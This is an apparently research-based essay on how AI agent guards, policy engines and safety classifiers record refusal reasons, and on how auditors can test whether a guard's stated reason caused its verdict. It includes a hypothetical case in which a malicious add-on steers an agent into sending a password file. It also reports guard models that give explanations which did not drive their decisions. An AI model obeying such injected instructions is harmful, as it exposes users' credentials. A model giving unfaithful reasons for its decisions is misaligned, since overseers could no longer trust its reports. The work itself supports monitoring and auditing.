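A full record can still name one primary reason, which is useful for a short message or a chart. The rule for choosing that reason determines what counts of primary reasons mean.

The simplest way to choose which reason to report is to take the first check that fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one program rejects cancellations the airline's policy forbids, and another rejects changes to any record the agent hasn't read. An agent that tries to cancel an ineligible booking without looking it up fails both checks, but only the first rejection is counted.

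Reddy and colleagues audited their programs by comparing each rejected call with a reference solution to the task. The cancellation program rejected 161 calls, none of which the reference solution makes. A program for baggage rules rejected 42 calls, 40 of which the reference solution does make. The audit usefully exposed a bad rule, but it doesn't check whether a program refused for the right reason. If the baggage program misread its rule and rejected a call that was wrong for some other reason, the audit would still count the refusal as correct.

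Another rule selects reasons by severity. MAS-Guard has four outcomes: block, ask the user to confirm, send the agent feedback, or allow. If the checks disagree, it applies the most restrictive outcome. Suppose the payment company set its recipient and limit checks to block, and its sign-off check to ask for confirmation. The software would block the $4,800 payment and join the reasons from the first two checks. It would keep the sign-off result in the metadata but leave it out of the main reason, so a bookkeeper who read only that reason would fix two problems and then run into the third. The operator sets the outcome for each check in advance, so changing a setting can change the reported reason without changing which actions are blocked.

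A counterfactual test determines whether an action would still be refused without a particular check. It works perfectly when there is only one reason for the refusal. When several checks failed and each was enough to block the action, removing any one of them leaves the refusal in place, so the test identifies none of them as necessary. Choosing one reason then requires a tie-break rule, which *RuntimeTickets* fixes in advance.

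A ticket selects from the host system's permissions and also sets three obligations. *Recipient* requires the right address, *Valid* requires the right kind of file, and *Sum* limits the total amount sent. Suppose an agent's task is to send one report to an approved address, and it has already done so. A malicious add-on then gets the agent to send a file of passwords, unencrypted, to the same address.

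1. The gate tests whether the ticket covers this address. It does, so the gate continues. (Otherwise it would record "not granted" and test none of the obligations.)
2. The gate tests all three obligations. Recipient passes. Valid fails because the file isn't a report, and Sum fails because the ticket allows only one send.
3. One failure is enough to deny the request, so the gate refuses it and records both.
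4. The host works out which layer caused the refusal. Its own permissions and budget would have allowed the send, so the cause is a ticket rule.
5. The host ignores Valid and tests whether another ticket rule would still deny the request. Sum would, so Sum becomes the primary reason.

The log therefore records an attempt to send a file of passwords as exceeding the limit on sends. If the agent had tried to send the passwords before sending the report, only the Valid check would have failed, and the primary reason would have been that the file was the wrong one.

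*RuntimeTickets* reports 395 refusals for a file that failed Valid and 73 for exceeding Sum. No other ticket rule would have denied any of the 395 requests, but any of the 73 may also have failed Valid. Between 395 and 468 refused sends therefore had a bad file, not counting sends the gate refused before testing the obligations. The gate's records list every failed obligation, so anyone who has them can find the exact number.

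*LeanGuard* shows what an analyst can do without a primary reason. Sankar and colleagues count each stopped call under every category it falls into:

| Category | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing authority or consent | 572 |
| Invalid call | 551 |
| Required earlier step missing, or wrong order | 411 |
| Prohibited by policy | 313 |
| Wrong current state | 157 |
| Software fault | 72 |

These counts add up to 2,076, although there were only 1,702 calls. If the software faults overlap with nothing else, the other 1,630 calls account for 2,004 entries, which is 374 more than one per call. Each call in several categories adds one to four extra entries, so between 94 and 374 calls fall into more than one category. Some calls also had more than one problem within a category. Of the 572 authorization failures, 338 lacked the customer's confirmation and 268 involved something the customer didn't own,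 so at least 34 had both problems.

The full sets of failed checks also show what would happen without a particular rule, which a one-reason log can't show. Two of LeanGuard's rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Calls failed these two rules 179 times, but dropping both would release only the 164 calls that failed nothing else.

Even a complete list of failed checks can exaggerate how much went wrong. In simulated medical tasks, LeanGuard refused to let agents register a patient, and most of their later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. These failures were real but had a common cause, so it helps if a record links to earlier refusals in the same task.

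### Policy engines that return a set of denials

A company can get a full list of failed checks without writing its own gate. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source engine, runs policies written in a language called Rego. A policy author can define "deny" as a set, so that each broken rule adds its own message. The caller refuses the action if the set contains anything. For the $4,800 payment, the set would contain three messages.

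If a Rego rule refers to a field that the request doesn't contain, the comparison is undefined, which is neither true nor false, and the rule adds no message. A payment request with no amount would therefore produce no message about the limit and would appear to pass that check. The policy author can fix this by adding a rule that denies any payment without an amount.

Recording every failed rule also makes bugs easier to find. Oathpost runs each request through OPA and through a second engine written in Python, and gives no decision if the two produce different sets of failed rules. Comparing only the decisions would miss some bugs. If one engine wrongly found the $4,800 payment to be within the spending limit, both would still refuse it because of the recipient. Shaw tested the comparison by making small changes to the engines' code. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 (66%) made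 the engines disagree on at least one test case. Five faults in code that both engines share changed their answers in the same way, so Shaw caught them only by comparing the answers with expected results that a person had written down.

XACML, an access-control standard from OASIS, gives each rule one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable or indeterminate, which means that an error prevented an answer. A "combining algorithm" then merges the results into one decision. Under "deny-overrides", the decision is deny if any rule returns deny. Under "first-applicable", the first rule that applies determines the decision. With either algorithm, an engine can stop before it has evaluated every rule, and under deny-overrides a denial also hides any error in another rule.

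XACML rules can include notes, called advice, that the engine returns with its decision. A policy author could use them to give a reason for each denial. But the engine returns advice only from rules it has evaluated, so some reasons may be missing if it stops at the first denial. A company that wants every reason should test its engine with a request that breaks several rules.

### One policy at four interception points

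Software can record failed checks only for requests that reach it. Oathpost can intercept an agent's action in four places: inside the agent's program, at a gateway in front of its tools, at a network proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four use the same decision service, so the same action should produce the same record in each place.

Shaw ran about 1,500 test cases through all four, most of them generated to include awkward values. Wherever the gateway, proxy or hook could carry a case and got a decision, the decision, the verdict on every rule and the audit record matched those from inside the agent's program. Each run included 1,865 of these comparisons. The hook couldn't carry 77% of the cases, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the tests.

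The exception was five cases containing an integer of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, or a negative number of similar size. The hook measured each request's size before requesting a decision, using a library that can't write such numbers. When the library failed with an error, the hook treated the request as too large and never requested a decision from the decision service. When checked inside the agent's program, or at the gateway or proxy, the same calls produced a full record of a denial for exceeding the policy's maximum value.

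If the operator had set the hook to refuse calls whenever a decision was unavailable, the hook refused with the reason "argument_too_large" and left no decision record. That refusal was misattributed, and the setting would also have blocked calls that the policy allows. Under the default setting, the hook gave no verdict and added one to a counter of missing records. The coding agent's own permission system then decided whether the call ran. An honest agent could trigger this too, since 64-bit account and transaction numbers can be larger than 2⁵³.

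Shaw also broke the connecting software on purpose. In 217 cases, the fault removed the details of a call before the decision service received it. In 97 of them, the decision was the same, and Shaw detected the fault only by comparing the recorded request with the original. If a fault lost the amount of the $4,800 payment, the system would still refuse the payment because of the recipient, and nobody would notice the fault until a large payment to an approved supplier went through. A record should therefore contain the action both as the agent proposed it and as the checks received it.

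Shaw built Oathpost and wrote its tests, so the agreement between the four points is weak evidence about other products. The defect is more useful for understanding them, because any system that inspects a request before the policy engine does could have a similar defect.

### A record for the $4,800 payment

Suppose the company has since added a fourth check, for duplicate invoices, and the agent left out the invoice number. A full record of the refusal could look like this:

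| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task and attempt | Task 310, attempt 1 | Is this a new action or a retry? |
| Earlier refusals in the task | None | Could another refusal have caused this one? |
| Time and place | 14:05:02, payment gateway | When and where did the software stop the payment? |
| Action as proposed | $4,800 to supplier 77, no invoice number | What did the agent try to do? |
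| Action as checked | Identical | Did any details get lost on the way? |
| Policy version | 12 | Which rules applied at the time? |
| Decision | Refused | Did the payment go through? |
| Recipient check | Failed: supplier 77 not on list version 31 | Did the company know this supplier? |
| Limit check | Failed: $4,800 against $1,000 | Did the agent try to overspend? |
| Sign-off check | Failed: no approval found (finished after the refusal) | Had a person agreed to the payment? |
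| Duplicate-invoice check | Not run: no invoice number | Could there be another reason? |
| All checks finished | No, one not run | Is the set of reasons complete? |
| Primary reason and rule | Recipient, first failure in order | Which reason goes into the charts, and why? |
| Sole reason | None | Would fixing one problem release the payment? |
| Stated reason | "Payment declined" | What did the agent receive? |

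Not everyone who handles the refusal needs to see all of this, and the company can use the last field to tell the agent less than it records. The software can work out the primary reason, the sole reason and the completeness field from the individual results. If the company later decides to choose the primary reason by severity instead of order, it can recalculate its old charts rather than start new ones.

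If the earlier $200 payment to the same supplier had included an invoice number as well as a manager's signature, the primary reason for blocking it would still have been "recipient". But the record would have shown that the other three checks passed, so the bookkeeper would have known that adding the supplier to the list was enough.

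## Labelling written refusals with more than one reason

A language model that declines the $4,800 payment in its own words leaves no list of failed checks. It might write, "I can't send this because the supplier isn't approved, and payments this large need a manager." To count that refusal, a person or another model has to read it and decide which reasons it gives. (Whether those reasons influenced the decision is a separate question.) The labels depend on which categories are available and how many the reader may assign to one refusal.

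### Why refusal categories overlap

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts chatbot refusals into 16 categories. Some cover things a model should not do, such as helping someone break the law, revealing personal information or writing explicit content. Others cover things it cannot do, such as producing an image or describing events that happened after its training ended.

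The researchers gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive because some refusals have more than one ordinary reason. For example, a text-only model has to refuse a request for a graphic image both because the image would break the content rules and because the model can't make images.

Exclusive categories are still possible but no longer intuitive. A designer could add a category for requests that are "explicit and impossible", but would then need one for every other combination, and 16 categories have 65,535 combinations. Alternatively, the designer could decide that "cannot" always takes precedence over "should not". Every refusal would then have one label, but requests for graphic images would be labelled "cannot" and left out of a count of requests for explicit content.

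A refusal can also have two reasons of the same kind. In another example from von Recum and colleagues, a user asks for a video showing π to 10³⁰ digits, one digit per frame. The task exceeds the model's skills and requires an output format it can't produce.

A refusal can also get two labels for a single reason. In this taxonomy, copyright has its own category but is also part of legal compliance, so a refusal to print song lyrics could get both labels. One way to tell the difference is to imagine removing one of the reasons. A model that could make images would still refuse to make the graphic image, so that refusal is overdetermined. But removing the legal problem with the lyrics would also remove the copyright problem, so both labels describe the same reason.

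The choice of categories affects how many refusals seem to have several reasons. Many refusals in the data appealed to ethics, mostly alongside a more specific reason, but the researchers left out "ethical considerations" as a category because it overlapped too much with the others. If they had kept it, more refusals would have had two labels.

### How often refusals get several labels

The resulting dataset reflects older chatbots, because its 8,650 refusals come from public collections of training data and conversations that existed by 2024. One of eight annotators labelled each refusal and could assign several categories. They gave one label to 72.4% of the refusals, two labels to 25.5%, and three or four to 2%. That is about 1.3 labels per refusal, so recording only one per refusal would lose 23% of the labels, far less than death statistics lose by using a single cause.

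The annotators may have missed some second reasons. GPT-4o first suggested one category for each refusal, which the annotator confirmed or changed. Adding a second label took extra effort, and the annotators' incentives depended on how many refusals they finished, not on how many labels they assigned. Von Recum and colleagues think this probably caused a strong bias towards single labels. Overlapping categories, such as copyright and law, have the opposite effect, so the share of refusals with several independent reasons could be higher or lower than the 27.5% that received several labels.

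Four annotators also independently labelled 501 of the refusals without seeing any machine suggestions. The researchers chose these refusals to be as varied as possible, so the set contains more unusual and confusing cases than a random sample would. All four annotators used the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and at least three agreed on one category for more than 70%. The annotators used four or more different categories between them for 10% of the refusals.

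The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Comparing each annotator with the majority gave values from 0.50 to 0.61, so observed disagreement was 39% to 50% of the level expected by chance. The researchers describe this as moderate agreement and would consider 0.67 sufficient.

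Some of the disagreement was about refusals that gave no reason or only a vague one, so annotators had to guess from the request. Other refusals had two or three good labels. Suppose two labels fit the graphic image equally well, and two annotators each pick one at random. They will agree only half the time, although neither makes a mistake. So an auditor who sees low agreement should look at the disagreements before concluding that the annotators are careless.

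When von Recum and colleagues let language models choose several categories, the models usually gave just one and occasionally gave a long list that made little sense. The researchers therefore restricted them to one category, and the best model matched the human majority 52% of the time. A much cheaper classifier did about as well. It matched at least one annotator 78% of the time, so roughly a quarter of its answers agreed with an annotator but not with the majority. The researchers don't recommend the classifier for finding every reason because they trained it on artificial refusals with one label each.

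### Perfect agreement on one label

A clear rule can raise agreement to 100% and still lose the second reason. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and studied the 2,461 replies in which a model declined in its own words. Each of these refusals has one of four labels:

| Rationale | What the refusal appeals to | Share of refusals |
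|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
| None | Nothing, as in "I can't help with that" | 23% |
| Policy | The model's own rules or programming | 6% |
| Capacity | Something the model is unable to do | 1% |

Two of the researchers independently labelled 77 refusals and agreed on all of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 1, where kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The correction for chance matters here because one label is so common that two people assigning labels at random in the proportions above would agree about 55% of the time. GPT-5.5, the model that labelled the full set, gave the same label as the humans for 72 of the 77 refusals (93.5%), a kappa of 0.86.

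The agreement depends on a rule for refusals with more than one reason. The annotator finds the phrase that declines the request, such as "I cannot", and keeps the reason closest to it. If there is no such phrase, the annotator keeps the first reason in the reply.

Two of the examples the researchers gave GPT-5.5 as guidance show what the rule discards. In one, a model asked to recruit for a terrorist group answers that this isn't within its "programming or ethical guidelines", and the refusal is labelled "policy". In the other, which is labelled "capacity", a model asked why the president is stupid answers that it has no view on anyone's intelligence and that such claims would be inappropriate.

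Some of the lost information is recorded elsewhere in the data, because the researchers also marked features that can occur together, such as apologies and explicit condemnation of the request. The recruitment example is marked for condemnation, so a reader could find it by searching for "policy" refusals with that mark. The example about the president doesn't have that mark, and none of its labels show that the model also called the request inappropriate.

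The perfect agreement is therefore good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that each refusal had only one rationale. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are ambiguous because refusals often combine ethical language with policy-like phrasing.

Ethics is the largest category, but *Cannot or Should Not?* left it out because it overlapped with all the others. The newer study includes harm and illegality under ethics, which merges several of the older study's categories. This broad category suits a study of whether models attribute their refusals to the user, their own rules or their own limitations, but an overseer who wanted to know what users had asked for would need the finer categories.

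The 23% of refusals with no stated reason are a problem for any method that relies on the text. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. An annotator can guess the reason from the request, but then the label describes the request rather than what the model wrote.

### Reducing many judgments to one

Voting can also remove reasons. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, running each prompt five times per model. Three other models judged most of the replies and classified the reasons for refusals into 16 categories. The reason recorded for a reply is the one the judges chose most often. The most common recorded reason across a model's five replies to a prompt then becomes the label for all five, so as many as 15 judgments can be reduced to one label.

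If two judges always choose "safety policy" and the third always chooses "biosecurity concern", a third of the judgments are for biosecurity, but the final label doesn't include it. Voting on each reply and then across replies can also discard the reason with more votes. Suppose there are five replies. "Safety policy" wins three of them by two votes to one, and "biosecurity concern" wins the other two by three votes to none. Biosecurity has nine of the 15 votes but loses by three replies to two.

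The two categories can overlap, because a refusal can cite a safety policy about biosecurity. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) have "safety policy" as their recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues consider this consistent with a small set of standard refusal messages. Their coding may also contribute to the high share, because they recorded "safety policy" without asking the judges when a filter on AWS's model-hosting service blocked a reply. Readers can't tell from the 99.8% how many of these refusals also raised a biosecurity concern.

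The judges agreed closely on how far each reply complied with the request, with an average alpha of 0.887. That figure doesn't cover the reasons, so it can't support them.

### Measuring how many reasons a labeller finds

If a refusal can have several labels, a score has to account for answers that are partly right. Suppose a model labels four refusals of supplier payments for which a careful reader has already worked out the correct labels.

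| Refusal | Correct labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier isn't approved, the amount is over my limit and nobody has signed it off." | Recipient, limit, sign-off | Recipient, limit |
| "The supplier isn't on the list, and $4,800 is above my limit." | Recipient, limit | Recipient |
| "This supplier isn't approved." | Recipient | Recipient |
| "A manager has to approve this first." | Sign-off | Limit |

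The model found four of the seven correct labels, missed three and added one wrong label. Four common measures rate this result quite differently. Two of them use the F1 score, which is lower when a labeller misses labels or adds wrong ones. It is calculated as 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of refusals whose whole set of labels is right | 1 of 4, or 25% |
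| Coverage | Share of correct labels found in each refusal, averaged over refusals | (2/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 54% |
| Micro-F1 | One F1 score for all the labels together | 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | A separate F1 score for each category, then the average | (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.50 |

Macro-F1 is lower than micro-F1 because the model never finds a missing sign-off. It scores zero on that category, which makes up a third of the macro average however rare missing sign-offs are. A looser measure that only checks whether the model found at least one correct label would give 75% and hide most of the problem.

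Coverage needs to be paired with a second measure because it doesn't penalise wrong labels. A model that assigned all three labels to every refusal would have a coverage of 100%. In this small example, it would also have a micro-F1 of 0.74 and a macro-F1 of 0.73, both better than the real labeller's scores. The scores from this all-labels approach are worth calculating for any new dataset, since a labeller that can't beat them isn't identifying the reasons for refusals very well.

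The gap between the two F1 scores can be large in practice, as Dong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *GMP*, a benchmark for content moderation. Its main test of overlapping rules has 1,400 texts, and models have to find every rule that each text breaks. Of the 980 texts that break a rule, 793 (81%) break at least two. This rate is artificial, because the researchers wanted a high proportion of such texts and used a model to merge short texts on related topics so that violations would occur together.

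Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of 0.54. Insults occur 575 times in the test and drug abuse 34 times, so insults have about 17 times as much influence as drug abuse on micro-F1 but the same influence on macro-F1. A platform that saw only the micro-F1 could easily overestimate how well the model finds rare violations.

A low F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-30B had similar micro-F1 scores, 0.72 and 0.70, but Kimi K2's coverage was 0.64 and Qwen3-30B's was 0.80. This suggests that Kimi K2 mostly missed labels and Qwen3-30B assigned too many. An overseer searching for hidden violations might prefer Qwen3-30B's mistakes, since a person can remove a wrong label more easily than find a missing one.

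These results also suggest that the restriction to one category in *Cannot or Should Not?* is out of date, although labelling harmful texts is a somewhat different task from labelling refusals. With "thinking mode" on, DeepSeek-V3.1's coverage fell from 0.86 to 0.63 and GLM-4.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.79. DeepSeek's scores need some caution because Dong and colleagues tested it against benchmark labels it had helped produce. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. People settled the labels only when the three models disagreed completely.

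### The ceiling for a guard that gives one category

Many systems cannot report a second category. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to screen another model's prompts and answers. GSPR's prompt contains instructions, a list of safety policies, the text to check and an output format. The policies can change between uses, so GSPR can work with many taxonomies. But its output contains only a verdict of safe or unsafe and, for unsafe texts, one category.

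GSPR's training reinforces giving only one category. For an answer in the right format, a correct verdict earns 0.55 points and a matching category earns another 0.45. If a text breaks two rules but the training data labels only one, GSPR gets 0.55 for choosing the other, the same as for choosing a category that doesn't apply. One test set, from OpenAI, allows several labels per text, but GSPR still gives one.

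One category is enough to block a text, and it keeps the answer short. The cost is in the log. GMP's published label counts show how much even a perfect guard of this kind would miss:

| Violations in the text | Unsafe texts | Labels | Labels a perfect one-category guard finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 187 | 187 |
| 2 | 681 | 1,362 | 681 |
| 3 | 96 | 288 | 96 |
| 4 | 13 | 52 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
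| Total | 980 | 1,904 | 980 |

The guard would block every unsafe text, allow every safe one and never name a wrong category, but it would still miss 924 of the 1,904 labels. Its coverage would be 57% and its micro-F1 0.68, and it would give the exact set of labels for only 19% of the unsafe texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes mistakes but has a higher micro-F1 because it can give more than one answer. A guard limited to one answer could score higher on natural data, since fewer texts would break several rules.

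### A labelling procedure

The problems in these studies suggest a way to label written refusals without losing so many reasons.

1. **Keep two sets of labels.** One set has the reasons the refusal gives, and the other has the rules and limitations that apply to the request. A model that refuses the graphic image might mention only that it can't make images, which would put one label in the first set and two in the second.
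2. **Ask about every category separately.** The annotator answers yes, no or unclear for each. Choosing from a list makes it tempting to stop at the first category that fits, which is stop-at-first evaluation done by a person.
3. **Copy the words that support each yes.** If no words in the refusal support a label, it doesn't belong in the first set.
4. **Include "no reason given" as an answer.** Otherwise annotators will guess, and their guesses will look like the model's reasons.
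5. **Test the effect of machine suggestions.** Hide them for a random sample and compare the number of labels per refusal. Pay annotators for their time so that a second label doesn't cost them money.
6. **Have two or more people label a sample independently.** Save each person's answers, not just the majority's, and calculate agreement for each category. If people can't separate two categories, define them better or merge them.
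7. **Choose any primary reason last.** A fixed rule such as "closest to the refusal phrase" works well, as long as the other labels stay in the record.
8. **Score a model before it takes over.** Compare it with the human labels on all four measures, and check whether it gives about as many labels per refusal as people do.

For the refusal at the start of this section, an annotator would answer yes for the recipient, because the model wrote that "the supplier isn't approved", and yes for the sign-off, because it wrote that such payments "need a manager". Whether the refusal also cites the limit is unclear. "Payments this large" could refer to the agent's $1,000 limit, or it could be a mistaken claim that only large payments need a sign-off. If a second annotator disagreed and answered yes for the limit, the record would keep both answers, and anyone counting attempts to overspend could decide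 whether to include this one. The second set would contain all three reasons, since the annotator can compare the payment with the company's rules.

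## Testing whether the stated reason caused the refusal

Suppose the company leaves its payment decisions to a guard, a language model that reads the policy, allows or refuses each payment, and explains why. The guard refuses the $4,800 payment and writes, "The supplier isn't approved." A bookkeeper can confirm this in a few seconds from the list of approved recipients, but still won't know whether the guard refused the payment for that reason.

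An auditor needs to ask whether the cited rule applies to the payment, whether it influenced the decision, and whether it was the only influence. The answers can differ, as these four possible histories of the refusal show:

| What happened | Does the rule apply? | Did it influence the decision? | Was it the only influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier isn't on the list, and the guard refused only because of that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
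| The supplier isn't on the list, and the guard refused because of that and the amount | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier isn't on the list, but the guard refused because of the amount | Yes | No | No |
| The supplier is on the list, but the guard misread the list and refused because of that | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, only the missing approval influenced the guard, but it was not the only reason to refuse, because the action also broke two other rules that the guard missed. In the last row, the stated reason is faithful, but the refusal is still misattributed.

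Comparing the payment with the policy answers the first question. The other two need an experiment, because they depend on what the guard would have done if something had been different.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Stated reasons are often wrong, even when the decision is correct. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge whether memes are harmful and explain why. Each harmful meme was labeled with a detail that the explanation should get right, such as the type of target the meme attacks. The table shows how often two models correctly called a meme harmful but got this detail wrong. It excludes explanations that misdescribed the image.

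| Subject of the memes | Detail | Qwen3-8B-VL | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Type of target | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| US politics | Type of target | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| Misogyny | Type of misogyny | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | Stance | 45.1% | 33.0% |

A platform that recorded these explanations as its reasons would remove the right memes but record the wrong reason for many of them. The larger model did better on three of the datasets and worse on the fourth. Another language model compared the explanations with the labels, so some of the errors may be its own. The figures also don't measure whether the stated reason influenced the decision. A model that names the wrong target may have condemned the meme because it misread the target.

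*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check that needs only the guard's output. The check tests whether the explanation applies the policy correctly, and then whether the verdict follows from the explanation. Some guards describe a serious risk but allow the text, while others describe the text as harmless but block it. An auditor can find blocks that contradict their explanations by reading the refusal log.

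An explanation can pass both checks without having influenced the verdict. To make training examples, the same researchers gave a model the correct verdict and asked it to write an explanation. That explanation may apply the policy perfectly and lead logically to the verdict, but it could not have influenced the verdict because it was written afterward.

### Removing the rule

If the guard reads its rules from a written policy, an auditor can delete the cited rule and see whether the verdict changes. The $200 payment from earlier is a simple example because its only problem is the unapproved supplier.

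1. List every rule that the payment breaks. Here there is one.
2. Run the guard again on the unchanged payment and policy, several times if its verdicts vary, and note how often it refuses.
3. Delete the recipient rule, leave everything else alone, and run the guard the same number of times. The right verdict is now to allow the payment.
4. Put the rule back, delete a rule that has nothing to do with the payment, and run the guard again. This is the control, and it should change nothing.
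5. Compare the refusal rates. If refusals fall in step 3 but not in step 4, the recipient rule influenced the decision.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a version of this test on DynaBench, a set of conversations that each come with a policy of about 14 rules on average. They took conversations that break their policy, deleted every rule each one breaks, and kept the rest. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when the same model reasoned in writing first. It changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply custom policies.

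When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three guards labeled nearly everything safe. So DynaGuard-8B seems to have needed a policy of some kind to flag something as unsafe, but often didn't need the rule it was supposed to enforce.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it correctly flagged only about 7% of all examples, compared with 21% when it reasoned first and 18% for DynaGuard-8B. It's unclear whether the 64% includes conversations the model had called safe from the start. If it does, a guard that calls everything safe would score 100%. The gap between 82% and 36% is more convincing because those two guards flagged similar numbers of violations. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by testing only cases the guard refused in step 2. The experiment also lacked the control in step 4.

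Li and colleagues then reordered the rules without changing their content, using a second benchmark in which a single rule determines the right verdict for each example.

| Guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
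| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

In these guards, unlike in most rule engines, the order of the rules changes the decision. Chance probably explains little of this effect. The researchers turned random sampling off where they could, and the randomness that remained in a smaller DynaGuard model changed its accuracy by only about a point. Shuffling the rules doesn't test any particular stated reason, but it reveals the influence of a rule's position in the list, which is unlikely to appear among a guard's stated reasons.

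The guard that Li and colleagues built in response gives a verdict and lists the number of each rule it finds broken. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that the guard cited the right rule number 91% to 95% of the time. Yet its verdict barely changed when they swapped that rule for one permitting the same behavior. An auditor who checked only the citations would have rated this guard highly. Swapping a rule is a stricter test than deleting it, because a guard might reasonably flag behavior that no rule mentions, but flagging behavior that a rule explicitly allows is harder to justify.

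High accuracy doesn't rule this problem out. Sadhu and colleagues also tried simple models that only count words and aren't given the policy. The best scored 0.982 on DynaBench, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of violations from everything else. Texts that break rules tend to look alike, so a guard can score well without using the rules.

Their solution is to cross two rules with two scenarios so that neither predicts the verdict alone. With payments, it could look like this:

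| Payment | Rule: refuse payments above $1,000 | Rule: refuse payments below $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 | Refuse | Allow |
| $200 | Allow | Refuse |

A guard that ignores the rule gives each payment the same verdict in both columns, so it gets half of the verdicts right. All the fast detectors in the study had this problem, but step-by-step reasoning avoided it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if the guard gets both right. A guard that blocks everything would get half of the verdicts right but none of the pairs.

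### When several rules would each be enough

Removing one rule can give a misleading result for the $4,800 payment, which breaks three rules. Suppose three guards refuse it and all write, "The supplier isn't approved." One applies all three rules, one applies only the recipient rule, and one ignores the policy and refuses because the payment looks suspicious.

| Rules removed | Follows all three | Follows only the recipient rule | Ignores the policy |
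|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recipient | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Limit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sign-off | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recipient and limit | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Recipient and sign-off | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Limit and sign-off | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| All three | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

If the auditor removes only the recipient rule, the first guard still refuses, just like the guard that ignores the policy. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the stated reason had no influence. The second guard looks the most trustworthy because it changes its verdict to "allow". Its stated reason is faithful, but the new verdict is wrong because the payment still breaks two rules. A scoring system that counts every change to "allow" as a success would reward this guard for missing an overspend.

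Li and colleagues avoided this by removing all the broken rules together. That distinguishes the third guard from the other two, but it can't show which rules the first two follow. To find out, the auditor has to remove the rules one at a time and in combination. With *n* broken rules there are 2^*n* − 1 possible removals, which is 7 for three rules, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

A shorter version is often enough. The auditor removes all the broken rules for the first test, then restores each one on its own. This takes *n* + 1 tests, so 4 for three rules and 11 for ten. If the guard allows the payment with no broken rules and refuses it with only the recipient rule restored, that rule is enough to cause a refusal. In the table, these four tests distinguish all three guards. They would not identify the cause if a guard refuses only when two rules are broken at once. Such a guard would allow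 the payment in all four tests despite having refused it originally, so the auditor would then test pairs.

Each test needs repeated runs if the guard's verdicts vary. With 20 runs, the margin of error for a refusal rate near 50% is about 22 percentage points, and with 100 runs it is about 10.

This test needs a complete list of the broken rules. Suppose the payment also duplicates an earlier invoice, but nobody labelled that violation. A careful guard will keep refusing after the auditor removes the three listed rules, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it ignores the policy. If 10% of the test cases have an unlabelled violation, a perfect guard can score only 90%. Annotators often stop after one label. In the training data that Li and colleagues used, only 7.5% of the unsafe examples are labelled with more than one broken rule, and some of the others may have violations that nobody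 recorded.

Missing labels probably don't explain DynaGuard-8B's result, though. They would have to affect 64% of the cases, and the reasoning model changed its verdict on 82% of those same cases. For other guards, the auditor can look at the refusals that remain after removing every listed rule. If the guard now cites a rule that isn't on the list, a person should check whether the label is missing.

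Even the full set of tests shows only which rules *can* cause a refusal, not which one did on this occasion. A stop-at-first engine that tests the recipient first would refuse without checking the amount, yet its results would match the first column exactly, since each rule is enough to cause a refusal when it's the only one left. For a rule engine, the log of which checks ran shows which rule caused the refusal. A language model has no such log, and the closest substitute is its written reasoning.

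### Changing the request instead of the rule

Many refusals by chat models come from training, so there is no written rule to delete. An auditor can change the request instead, for example by lowering the amount to $900 or naming an approved supplier.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this into a measure of faithfulness. They tested question answering rather than refusals, with three models and 30 questions in each of two subjects. For each question:

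1. GPT-4o listed the concepts in the question, such as people's jobs or incomes.
2. It rewrote the question with one concept removed or changed.
3. The tested model answered each version 50 times. The concept's *causal effect* is how far the distribution of answers moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.
4. GPT-4o counted how often the explanations presented the concept as an influence.
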